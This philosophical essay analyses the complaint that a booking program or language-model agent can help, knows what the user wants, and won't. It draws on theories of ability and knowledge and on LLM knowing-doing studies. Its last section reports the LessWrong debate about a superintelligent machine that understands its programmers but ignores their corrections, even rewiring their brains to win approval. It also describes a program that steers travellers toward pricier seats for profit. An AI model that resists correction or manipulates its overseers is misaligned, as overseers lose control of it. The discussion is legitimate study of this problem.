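Suppose the observer cuts a language model at its text output. The model writes text piece by piece from a fixed vocabulary, and those pieces can be combined to spell almost any string. The model can therefore, by position, write next week's lottery numbers or the shortest proof of a theorem that no mathematician has proved. So can every other model with the same vocabulary, including a bad one. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks each piece at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a good model would give, but they think hardly any claims about what it is able to do would be true.

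The same problem affects bookings, since a tool call is just text in a fixed format. Suppose the booking command needs a card number that the traveller has never given to anyone. Some string of digits would pay for the ticket, so at this cut the model can book it. But the model has no way to find those digits, just as the man has no way to find the President's number. The cut has to lie further in, where the signal is something like a decision to book this seat, and the model has to find the flight number and payment details itself.

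A conventional booking program may have a line of code that decides whether to run the booking routine, and an engineer can force the opposite decision. Nobody knows where to look for a single equivalent in a language model. The closest substitute is to change the input. The engineer can replace the policy and the conversation with a plain order to book a certain seat for a certain passenger, then see whether the model produces the right command. But she is then testing the model's ability by having it attempt the task, rather than choosing its output herself.

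### Tried, but couldn't

Given its position in the system, the downstairs controller in McCarthy's overheated house could not stop the flow of hot water, because no signal on its line would have moved the stuck valve. It makes sense to say that the controller tried, since it sent the signal that stops the flow when everything beyond it is working. "It won't turn off the water" would therefore have been a bad diagnosis.

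The family dealt with the fault by turning off the whole system until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy says the heating system was physically capable of doing this, although it may have had neither the knowledge nor the will. The stuck valve made it impossible to stop the flow upstairs, but the house could still be cooled. In the cut-line variant, the program can't send a booking to the database. But if it can transfer the traveller to a clerk whose own line works, some sequence of its outputs might still lead to a ticket. Whether it "can" depends on whether the program has to create the reservation itself or the traveller only has to get one.

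McCarthy also admits in this paper that he and Hayes had missed that sentences with "can" don't necessarily translate into single assertions about the world. To ask what would happen if a system's output were different, an observer has to change the output and leave everything else as it was. A theory often has parts that can be changed separately in this way, but the world rarely does. McCarthy takes a theory with three quantities, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a fourth that depends on them, *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), where *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5. If all three are now 1, it is true within the theory that *u* would be 5 if *x* were 2, because changing *x* means leaving *y* and *z* alone. Outside the theory, someone can object that if *x* were 2 then *y* would be 3, so *u* might not be 5.

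He thought this did no harm in practice. In his example, one ski instructor says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another says that he fell because of where he put his weight. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine an entire world in which the student bent his knees.

"The program could have booked the seat" has a definite meaning within a theory in which the program's output can vary while the flight, the fare and the database connection stay fixed. An airline manager might object that the program would have sent the command only under a laxer policy, and that someone else would then have bought the seat last week. She may be right, but she is using a different theory. McCarthy distinguished questions within an approximate theory, which are likely to have definite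 answers, from the question of whether the theory as a whole is justified.

This theory is unusually easy to test on software. An engineer can log in with the program's credentials, type the booking command herself and see whether a ticket appears. If one does, the program was in a position to supply it. This test is very nearly McCarthy and Hayes's cut, made on the real system.

### If it tried, it would

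The engineer would get the same ticket if the program were switched off, so her test reveals little about the program. Ability by trying is meant to fill this gap. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces its history. (Agentive modals are words like "can" and "is able to" when people use them to connect an agent with an action.) David Hume had already defined acting freely with an "if", and in 1912 G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something if and only if he would do it if he chose to. Critics pointed out that people do some things without choosing to, and that a choice can get in the way of a skilled performance. By the 1960s the favoured version was:

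*S* can do *X* if and only if, if *S* were to try to do *X*, *S* would do *X*.

Philosophers call this the conditional analysis. Kittle suggests that "try" did better than "choose" or "want" because choosing and wanting are mental events separate from the rest of the action, so a definition that uses them depends on a theory of how all actions come about. On the usual account, trying is the action itself under another description. Brian O'Shaughnessy, whom Kittle cites, held that trying to do something means intentionally doing, for that purpose alone, whatever one thinks is needed to succeed if outside conditions are favorable. McCarthy's heating controller fits this description fairly well, apart from the word "intentionally".

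The best-known attack on the early versions is J. L. Austin's lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956). One of Austin's examples is a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He may be right even though he tried and failed. This is a reason to require only that the system would reliably succeed, since a good golfer holes nearly all such putts. Austin also said that "he can" may mean that he has the ability, the opportunity, or both here and now. He called the last the "all-in" sense.

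Kittle illustrates the difference with Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben has the general ability to swim, but not the specific ability to swim to the child now. Some philosophers would say that the ropes mask his ability, as bubble wrap masks the fragility of a vase. A general ability can also be specified in more or less detail. In another of Kittle's examples, the ability might be Dina's ability to drive a 16-seater minibus, to drive one along narrow, icy roads, or to do so one-handed. Similarly, "It can book a seat" is short for several related claims, some of which specify the flight, the means of payment or the state of the line.

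The conditional analysis is harder to apply to things that don't act in any ordinary sense. People say that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction and that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, though neither tries to do anything. Ability by position applies to the asteroid without difficulty. Anyone who applies the conditional analysis to a booking program has to explain what would count as the program's trying.

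### Unable to try

Keith Lehrer published the most damaging counterexample in 1968, and Roderick Chisholm made much the same objection. In Kittle's version, someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets. Larry has a pathological aversion to them and can't even try to take one. If he did try, he would succeed, since the bowl is in front of him and his arm works. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he can take a sweet. But if he can take one only by trying, and he can't try, it seems he can't take one.

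The problem is the form of the analysis, which splits an action into an attempt and a result and connects them with an "if". It tells us whether the result would follow if the agent made the attempt, but leaves open whether the agent can make it.

To repair the analysis, Chisholm added the condition that nothing already in place is causally sufficient to stop the agent from making the attempt. Larry's aversion is sufficient to stop him, so he lacks the ability. But this condition is useless for a conventional booking program. Whenever such a program doesn't attempt a booking, its code and data together are sufficient to stop it, so it would be able to attempt only what it does attempt. This is close to the notion of "can" that McCarthy and Hayes called superfluous.

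Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan revived the conditional analysis in "Agentive Modals" (2017). On their account, an agent can do something if some action is practically available to it and it would do the thing if it tried that action. The action tried need not be the thing done. For example, a nervous dancer may dance badly whenever she tries to dance, but dance well if she tries only to follow her partner. Kittle argues that the objection from Larry's case still applies. If "practically available" means that the agent is able to try the action, the account defines ability in terms of ability. If it means less than that, Larry may again count as able, because reaching into a bowl is available to him in every respect except that he is unable to try it.

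Ability by position doesn't settle Larry's case either. He can take the sweet if the observer makes the cut at his nerves, but not if the cut lies behind the aversion, so that the aversion counts as one of his limits. To assess McCarthy's complaint, we have to decide how much of a program's unwillingness to count as a limit in the same way. An ordinary dislike of red sweets would give way if someone offered Larry enough money, and we would then say that he could have taken one all along, but Lehrer's example depends on an aversion that doesn't give way.

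### What counts as trying for a model

Harding and Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to language models in 2024. They use "the model" to mean only the function that takes a list of text pieces and scores each possible next piece. The prompt, the method for picking a piece from the scores and any filter on the output are background conditions. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions and across many instances of the task, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

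Harding and Sharadin use an output's being "directed at the task" in place of trying, and don't mind whether it deserves to be called trying. Their test is that the output should change when a tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not when she asks for "the sum of" the two numbers instead. If the prompt orders the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so it is no evidence that the model can add. A wrong answer can also count as trying, as long as it passes this test.

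To evaluate a model, the tester runs the task many times, discards the outputs that weren't attempts and measures how often the rest succeed. She repeats this under several sets of background conditions, and the model counts as able to do the task if it succeeds reliably under at least one of them. Suppose a booking agent attempts 40 of 100 bookings and completes 38 of them. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it is good at booking but often does something else, which is why its overall success rate is only 38%. They use the same distinction to explain two common ways of improving a model's answers. Worked examples in the prompt help get the model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does.

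They accept evidence from inside a model as well as from its behaviour, and think some cases will require internal evidence. No behavioural test can separate two abilities that lead to the same outputs in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there is little irrelevant detail to vary. They also warn against confident claims about a model that attempts a task only on a narrow range of instances.

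Whether an agent's promise seems directed at making a booking depends on what a tester changes. An agent that writes "I'll book your seat to Boston" will probably write "Denver" if the traveller asks for Denver, so the promise seems directed at the booking. But if the tester removes the booking command from the agent's tools and the agent still makes the same promise, the sentence is better explained as what a customer expects to read. A tester looking for an attempt to book would do much better to examine the tool call.

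This account also covers masked abilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that stops every harmful output before a user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the specific ability in the setting where people use it. Whether "it" can produce them therefore depends again on what "it" includes, in this case whether it includes the filter. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a component as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in every evaluation. An airline that always runs its agent with the same tools and filters could reasonably count them as part of the agent.

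Harding and Sharadin's account faces Larry's problem when training has stopped a model from trying. Developers commonly train a model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it much less likely to produce things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves the ability intact, so the model still succeeds if it tries, but it tries less often. This training involves few updates compared with the model's earlier training, a little further training can undo its effects, and the right prompt can get around them.

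Suppose that such training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try. Harding and Sharadin think people would want to say the model had lost the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They accept that this is a problem for their account, although they aren't sure that conditional is definitely true or false of such a model, given how little they mean by "trying". Their evaluation procedure doesn't settle the matter, because the tester would discard every output and have none left to count.

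They suggest borrowing the idea of practically available actions. For a model that only writes text, an action is available to the degree that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. The perfectly trained model would then lack the ability, as it should. But someone has to decide how unlikely an attempt must be before the model counts as unable. A very unwilling model could also count as unable, and McCarthy's complaint depends on the difference between being unwilling and being incapable.

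It would be better to ask whether any realistic prompt makes an attempt likely. A program that merely prefers another outcome will usually attempt the booking under some instruction, just as a change of prompt removed most of the leaning that Maier and colleagues measured. If no realistic prompt leads the program to attempt anything, it resembles Larry, and it seems right to call it unable. This proposal avoids the counterexample only by adding a condition about what can get the model to try, so the original conditional is no longer the whole test.

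### The six variants

In the reservation case, the system in both definitions is the program with its tools, and the condition is that the traveller has a ticket for the flight they asked for. Under ability by trying, the system can have the general ability to book seats but lack the specific ability.

| Variant | By position | By trying |
|---|---|---|
| Full flight | Cannot | Cannot now, but keeps the general ability |
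| Cut line | Cannot, unless there is another route to a ticket | Cannot now, but keeps the general ability |
| Misread request | Can | Can |
| Rule | Can, unless code blocks the command | Can, unless code blocks the command or training has removed the trying |
| Rival goal | Can | Can, if something would get it to try |
| Empty promise | Can, if there is a line to the database | Depends on whether the program has any way to attempt a booking |

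The conclusion about the full flight assumes that the program can't free a seat. If it can cancel other passengers' bookings, and the cancelled seats go back on sale, then some sequence of its outputs would supply a seat. The traveller presumably doesn't mean this by "it can give it to me". To exclude it, the traveller would need McCarthy's narrower sense of "can", which leaves out options with obviously bad consequences.

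In the case of the cut line, the program has done what would normally produce a ticket. McCarthy and Hayes's definition includes the word "eventually", so a delay doesn't rule out ability. If the line recovers in ten minutes, a program that keeps sending the command can supply the ticket, and one that gives up after the first error had the ability but didn't use it.

The program that misread the request can book the seat in both senses, but it is less clear that it can give the traveller what they want. If it decided to do what the traveller wants, it would watch the fare, just as the man who decided to ring the President would not know which digits to dial. But the program can ask a question, and a sequence of outputs that begins with a question might well end in the right ticket.

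If the rule is only in the policy text, the program can make the sale, and "I can't" means that it is not allowed to. If code blocks the command, the system as a whole really can't make the sale, although the model within it keeps its general ability to do so. If developers have instead trained the model to obey the rule, whether it can make the sale depends on whether any realistic prompt would still get it to try.

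The rival goal fits McCarthy's sentence best. The seat exists, the command works, and the program would use the command if it gave the cheaper sale more weight or if the traveller accepted the more expensive fare. An investigator has two independent tests of "can" here. She can type the command herself, and she can change the program's instructions and let it make the booking.

The definitions differ most over the empty promise. Under the definition based on position, a conventional program with no booking call can still supply the ticket if its connection to the database works, in the sense in which a switched-off computer can. Under the definition based on trying, it probably can't, because nothing in it would count as an attempt, and a program that did attempt the booking would be a different program. A language-model agent that promises and then loses its customer had the ability in both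 senses when it wrote the promise, because it could have called the booking tool instead. Once the conversation is over, it has lost the opportunity but not the general ability.

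## What it means to say that the system knows what the user wants

A program may be able to book any seat on the plane and still not know which one the traveller wants. McCarthy's complaint excludes this case because it includes the claim that the program knows what the user wants. But "it knows what I want" can mean at least four things, and a program can know in one sense but not in another.

| Reading | What has to be true | How to check |
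|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program's memory contains the request | Search the memory for "Boston" |
| Attribution | The program represents a seat to Boston as what this traveller wants | See whose wish the program takes it to be |
| Discrimination | The program would be in a different state if the traveller wanted something else | Change what the traveller wants and see whether the state changes |
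| Use | The program's choices depend on what it takes the traveller to want | Change that state and see whether the choices change |

Someone who complains that a system knows what they want and won't help seems to mean more than that it has stored their request. A voicemail system stores a request when a traveller leaves a message, and a notebook stores one when a clerk writes it down. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy suggests that a trip-planning program might ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books, but people don't complain that a notebook knows what they want and won't help.

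A conventional program can attribute the destination to the traveller by entering Boston under the traveller's name. A language-model agent has only the conversation, so it has to work out that "my sister is off to Denver but I need Boston" describes two people's plans. Attribution can also be right by luck, which discrimination rules out. If a program enters Boston for every caller because most callers want to go there, its entry for this traveller is correct, but it would have entered Boston even if the traveller had wanted Denver.

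The complaint "it knows, but it won't" needs attribution, discrimination and a limited form of use. The program must have the information in a form that could guide its choices, even if it doesn't lead to a ticket this time. If the traveller's wish could never affect those choices, the traveller would have no more reason to blame the program than to blame the notebook. But if knowing the wish required making the booking, the complaint would contradict itself.

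### Knowing as a kind of ability

The case for requiring even limited use comes from philosophers who compare knowing with being able to do something. In section 150 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that the grammar of "know" is closely related to that of "can", "is able to" and "understand". He was comparing how the words are used. John Hyman's "How Knowledge Works" (1999) goes further and defines knowing a fact as being able to do things for the reason that it is a fact, including refraining, believing, wanting and doubting. Someone who knows that the last train leaves at eleven can leave a party for that reason, or doubt a friend who mentions a train at midnight.

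This gives a short argument that knowledge which can't guide anything isn't knowledge:

1. To know a fact is to be able to be guided by it.
2. If a fact can't guide anything a system does, the system lacks this ability.
3. So the system doesn't know the fact.

The argument would fail if "can't" were replaced with "doesn't". People have many abilities they rarely use, so a program that has failed to book every time so far may still know what the traveller wants. What the traveller wants can also guide other things the program does, such as which flights it shows or which question it asks next.

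Hyman was writing about people, and a critic could object that a program never does anything for a reason. For software, we could require only that the program's output depend on the fact in a way that serves some goal an observer can ascribe to the program. A critic who rejects this weaker condition too will probably have to say that no booking program knows anything. The word "knows" would then not apply to the program in any of the six variants, so it couldn't help anyone tell a misread request from a cut line.

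McCarthy's thermostat is a good test of the argument. In his view, it still knows that the room is cold after someone has cut its furnace wires. He wanted to ascribe this knowledge because it would help someone repair the system. The repairer should look at the wiring if the thermostat knows the room is cold, and at the thermometer if it doesn't. McCarthy's "excuse" was that people may distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts.

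The ability account gives the same answer. The thermostat keeps its general ability to control the heat, and the cut wires mask that ability, much as the ropes masked Ben's ability to swim. An ordinary wall thermometer also changes with the temperature, but nobody says that it knows the room is cold. An electrician could connect it to a furnace, but she would be building a new control system. It is sometimes hard to tell repairing a connection from adding one, but the difference matters a good deal for language models.

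Colin Radford (1966) described a different separation between knowing and acting. Jean, a French-speaking Canadian, insists that he knows no English history. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, he hesitates and says 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he learned the date long ago and has forgotten doing so. Radford held that Jean knows the answer even though he is unsure of it and doesn't believe it. Other philosophers reply that Jean has no good reason to rely on the date, so he has kept only a tendency to produce it. On the ability account, Jean has at least part of the knowledge, because what he learned guides his answer, though he wouldn't bet on it. If Radford is right, a booking program that claims not to know which flight the traveller wants might still know, and an observer would have to look at what else it does to find out.

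Eric Schwitzgebel, who has written about "in-between" cases of belief since 2001, doubts that there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether someone believes something. In one of his examples, a driver reads that a bridge on his route to work is closed, but sets off towards it the next morning out of habit. If a passenger asked, he would say at once that the bridge was closed. For Schwitzgebel, believing something means having a cluster of dispositions to say, do and feel certain things. The driver has some of these and lacks others, and the accurate description is a list of which ones he has. This approach suits software well because an engineer can test the dispositions separately, but she still has to decide which of them a given complaint depends on.

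### What a model encodes but does not state

In many cases, language models seem to contain information that doesn't show in what they write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure this with factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. They define a model's knowledge of the answer to a question as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher.

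Some of Gekhman and colleagues' scoring methods use only what an outsider can observe, such as how likely the model is to write a given answer, or to write "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. If the probe ranks answers better than every method based on outside observation, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

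One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. The model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01, and in 1,000 attempts it never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The researchers compared two correct answers with four incorrect ones, for a total of eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

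Across about 1,700 questions and three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best outside method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the candidate answers perfectly even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

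The researchers kept the test facts out of the probe's training, so the probe can't simply have memorised the answers. The results are therefore good evidence of discrimination, since the model's internal state differs between right and wrong answers in a way that doesn't show in its writing. They are much weaker evidence of use, because the experiment doesn't show that any part of the model reads this difference. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, which shows that the information can guide a choice once someone adds a probe to read it.

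The models were also better at judging an answer than at producing one. A model uses the information when it judges, so it seems fair to say that it knows something it fails to state when it answers. If only the probe can find the information, it is safer to say that the model encodes it than that the model knows it.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap in a medical setting. They gave 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard, to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's replies flagged 45% of the hazards, while a probe had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other, as the paper does, means little. The program that sorted the replies also missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare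 provider", and a better version raised the share of hazards flagged from 45% to 73%.

The choice of cases is a further problem. A physician invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could only distinguish invented messages from real ones would score about 83%. The paper's probe did better than that, but some of what the paper calls the model's knowledge of hazards may be sensitivity to who wrote the message.

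Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model act on the signal. They changed its internal state by adding a direction that separated hazards it had caught from hazards it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. If the probe had found a broken connection between the signal and the model's actions, this method repaired it poorly, though a crude method can fail even where a connection exists.

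A booking agent has an easier task than these models in one respect, because it doesn't have to recall the traveller's request from training. The request is in the text its model receives on every turn. The more relevant experiments are therefore those in which a model states the right thing and then does something else.

### Stating the right action and taking another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested the model Gemma2 27B on 64 games of 50 steps. Each game has several buttons, and each button pays random amounts around its own average. A good player mostly presses the button that has paid best but sometimes tries the others. A standard algorithm does this by scoring each button on its average payout so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons pressed less often. The researchers told the model to write out this algorithm, compute the scores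 and act on them.

The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It more often pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried (58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction).

The model's trouble seems to lie mainly in trying new buttons. When the researchers made the agent try every button once at the start, the same model came close to the algorithm's performance. One observer could explain this by saying that the model prefers familiar payouts, so it knows which button it should press under the instructions but wants something else more. Another could say that the model's calculation didn't affect its choice. The experiment doesn't show which of them is right.

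*PaperGuide* (2026) applied a similar test with three options to a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The model got the calculation right in 13.7% of the steps, and in those steps it chose the right option 41.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Further training raised its accuracy to 16.5% for the calculation and 50.3% for the choice. A model that usually fails to work out the best option lacks the knowledge it would need to act on, so the 87% in the earlier experiment can't be generalized to other models.

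In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b about its surroundings as well as its plans. The model had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At points in its reasoning, the researchers made it pick a move and separately asked it factual questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Its preferred move changed from a good one to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it answered all six questions about the current state correctly. In three cases the paper describes, the model reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way.

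This case is much like that of the driver and the closed bridge. The researchers asked their questions in separate runs, so the answers show what the model would say if asked, but not that the same information was active when it chose the move. The model tends to answer correctly about the wall, as something that knew about it would, but it doesn't tend to act on that information. If we want to predict its next move, it would be a mistake to say that it knows about the wall.

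Other work suggests that these failures don't all have the same cause. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the gap between knowing and doing was the main source of error in every strong system it tested, and traced it to failure to combine facts, distraction by irrelevant cues, and poor choice of what to do next. In one test, a fast model read its situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, and no amount of extra facts did the same. This model lacked knowledge of how to reach its goal.

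The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model can write a correct algorithm but makes mistakes carrying it out. Running the algorithm in an ordinary interpreter avoids these mistakes. The model lacks an ability, so it would be as wrong to call it unwilling to do what it knows as to say this of someone who understands long division but loses track of the digits.

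### Broersen's disconnect

All of these experiments treat the gap as a matter of degree. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (Broersen, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that what a chatbot reports as true is never the basis for how it behaves in conversation, and that more training will hide this disconnect without removing it.

Broersen is willing to say that chatbots have knowledge, in roughly the sense that a text contains it. But he denies that they are knowledge-based agents, meaning agents that would have behaved differently if their knowledge had been different. In one of his examples, a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly, including obscure ones, and then make an illegal move. In another, he had a chatbot agree that it should comply with users' special requests and then asked it to stop responding, which it couldn't do. He admits that this may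 seem unfair, since designers build chatbots to always reply, but answers that a chatbot should then be able to report that it can't stop.

Broersen's main argument is that a language model's knowledge of the rules of chess doesn't cause its legal moves. The model learns to continue text, and it learns both descriptions of the rules and records of games as patterns in that text. These patterns usually agree because the people who wrote the text knew the rules and played by them. Broersen concludes that the agreement in the model is a correlation whose common cause is those people.

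Broersen supports this with a thought experiment about a model trained on texts that all state the rules of chess wrongly but discuss games that follow the correct ones. The model would recite the wrong rules but play by the right ones, and nothing in it would register a conflict. He didn't train such a model, because he thought existing chatbots gave enough evidence.

If the model behaved as he expects, that would show that training on text doesn't guarantee a connection between stated rules and play. It wouldn't show that a model trained on ordinary texts lacks this connection, since a network might well learn to use the rules in choosing moves when doing so helps it predict the games. The illegal moves are evidence only that knowledge of the rules fails to control some moves, which is also true of human beginners.

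There is also direct evidence against "never", at least for statements in the text that a model is processing. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the maze model's reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested move. When the probability was 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. Broersen's own test is whether the behaviour would have been different if the statement had been different, and here it would have been. If the model is only following learned patterns of continuation, as he could reply, those patterns are how the statement influences its behaviour.

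Broersen concedes something close to this in a footnote. Designers often give a chatbot written instructions that the user never sees, and he allows that its behaviour can be based on the knowledge in them, although he thinks this creates further disconnects. The same should hold for a traveller's request, which also reaches the model as text. So even if he is right about chess rules and ethical principles that a model learned in training, a booking agent may still know what the traveller has just asked for.

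Broersen also considers the objection that people don't always act on what they know. He answers that a person who is told about such a contradiction will give reasons or excuses, and will then change either the behaviour or the belief. A chatbot apologises because its training taught it to, and often makes the same mistake again. This is a real difference between a person and many chatbots, and a good reason to distrust an apology as evidence of knowledge, but it is weaker support for a general claim about mechanism. Schmied and colleagues rewarded models for the results of actions that followed their own written reasoning, and report that this narrowed the gap between reasoning and action. Broersen would say that the training had only hidden the disconnect, but he would then need to name some behaviour that we should expect from a hidden disconnect and not from a weak connection.

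### Which of the six programs knows

The program whose line was cut knows what the traveller wants, because it sent a command for a seat to Boston and would have sent a different one for Denver. Like the thermostat, it has kept its knowledge but can no longer affect the world. A program that promises a seat on a full flight also knows what the traveller wants, if it would have looked for or booked a different seat for a different request. If it didn't check the flight, it just doesn't know that the flight is full.

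In the rule variant, the program has to identify the request to determine that the rule forbids it. If it would sell the same traveller a permitted seat, the request clearly guides what it does. The rival goal gives stronger evidence that the program knows what the user wants, because a program that steers someone from a cheap seat to Boston towards a more expensive one has to keep track of what that person asked for. Neither case settles whether the program cares about what it knows.

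The misread request is the clearest case of a program failing to know what the user wants. The program stores the traveller's words, interprets them as a wish to wait for a lower fare, and efficiently watches the fare. But that interpretation is false, and nobody can know something false. The program also fails to distinguish this traveller from one who does want to wait, since it would treat both the same way. It may still know that the traveller is interested in Boston, but McCarthy's complaint requires the program to know that the traveller wants a reservation. The traveller who says "it knows I want a reservation" is therefore mistaken, however well the program can book seats.

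Whether a system that makes an empty promise knows what the user wants depends on the program. A conventional program that prints "I'll book it" whatever anyone types doesn't know what the traveller wants, even if the word "Boston" is in its memory. If it copies the destination into the message, it uses the request only for that line of text, and an observer might reasonably call this an in-between case. A language-model agent that would have booked the right seat on its next turn knew what the traveller wanted while the conversation lasted. Once the traveller leaves and there are no more turns, the transcript only records the request, as a notebook would.

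## What it means to say that the system wants to help

Evidence that a program understood a request isn't yet evidence that it wants to help. A good card player works out which card her opponent is hoping for and uses that knowledge to keep it from him. A booking program could similarly follow every detail of a traveller's request and use it only to sell something else.

### The genie that understands

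In 2013, contributors to LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in advanced AI, argued about an imagined genie, a machine of enormous intelligence and power. Someone wishes for her values to be fulfilled, and the result is a disaster. The genie was intelligent enough to understand her and powerful enough to do what she meant, and nobody designed it to hate her. The remaining explanation is that it understood her perfectly and didn't care what she meant.

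The argument that such a machine is possible depends on the order of events. Programmers have to write its goals at the start, when neither they nor the machine can state human values precisely. Later the machine becomes clever enough to see what they should have written. But nothing in its program makes it act on this discovery. The programmers would have had to write that instruction at the start too, with the same risk of getting it wrong. David Hume similarly thought that beliefs never move people to act without some desire.

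Richard Loosemore of Wells College took the opposite side. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) discusses a machine that is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. He thought it inconsistent to call a machine superintelligent and also suppose it would believe that benevolence might require this. Such a machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the plan came from a design error, it would go ahead only if it replied, "I don't care". Loosemore called the assumption behind this reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expected a machine built on it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

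A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that the machine could fully accept that its logic might be wrong but would never doubt its goal. If its programmers told it to make human brain chemistry match a certain sample as closely as possible, it would have no way to conclude that it was mistaken about wanting that.

Both sides accept that the machine understands what people meant, but they disagree about whether this gives it a reason to change its plan. If the machine has miscalculated and the drip won't produce the right chemistry, ignoring the programmers would be irrational by its own standards, and Loosemore is right. But if the drip would work and the programmers wrote down the wrong goal, the machine can agree with everything they say and carry on, just as a burglar can agree that the householder would rather keep the silver.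 Loosemore's contradiction arises only if the machine treats its stated goal as an estimate of what the programmers intended.

Engineers could build a machine that treats its goal this way, and Loosemore thought that any workable design would let a great many considerations shape its goals. That claim about which machines people are likely to build may well be true, but it doesn't make the other kind of machine incoherent.

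The two sides had a similar disagreement about a safeguard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Loosemore was criticising, liked the idea of code that checks the machine's goals against its programmers' intentions. But he warned that a machine with the goal of maximising the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. His objection works if the check is a constraint on every action, but not if approval is just one more quantity for the machine to increase.

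A traveller can run a small version of this test on a booking program by telling it, "No, I want the seat now." This correction should change what the program does if it misread the request, but not if it is pursuing revenue, because then the correction adds no new information.

### Wanting as trying to get

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." She set aside wishing, hoping and longing, since a person can do all of these without acting. Her example was a dog that smells meat behind a door and scratches around the edges. The dog has some idea of where the meat is and moves to get it.

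This suggests defining wanting by its role. A system wants an outcome if it tends to choose the actions it believes will lead to that outcome, and would choose other actions if it believed those would lead there instead. McCarthy's "It would be good if ..." beliefs count as wants only if they guide action, since a language model can easily write that it would be good if the traveller had a seat without acting on it. The definition doesn't require feeling. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy said that intelligent behaviour doesn't require love or hate, and he suspected that much of human motivation was accidental and not worth copying.

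A want can also lose to another want. McCarthy thought that young children and quite simple computer systems could represent "I can, but I won't" and behave accordingly. He described a typical chess program, which lists its possible moves, gives each one a score and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose a booking program works like this and adds points for pleasing the traveller to points for profit:

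| Option | Pleasing the traveller | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap seat, as requested | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Expensive seat | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The program offers the expensive seat. It would also offer that seat if pleasing the traveller earned no points, since it would then compare 1 with 6. In the first case, the program wants to please the traveller, but profit overrides that want. In the second, it has no such want, but the traveller sees the same behaviour.

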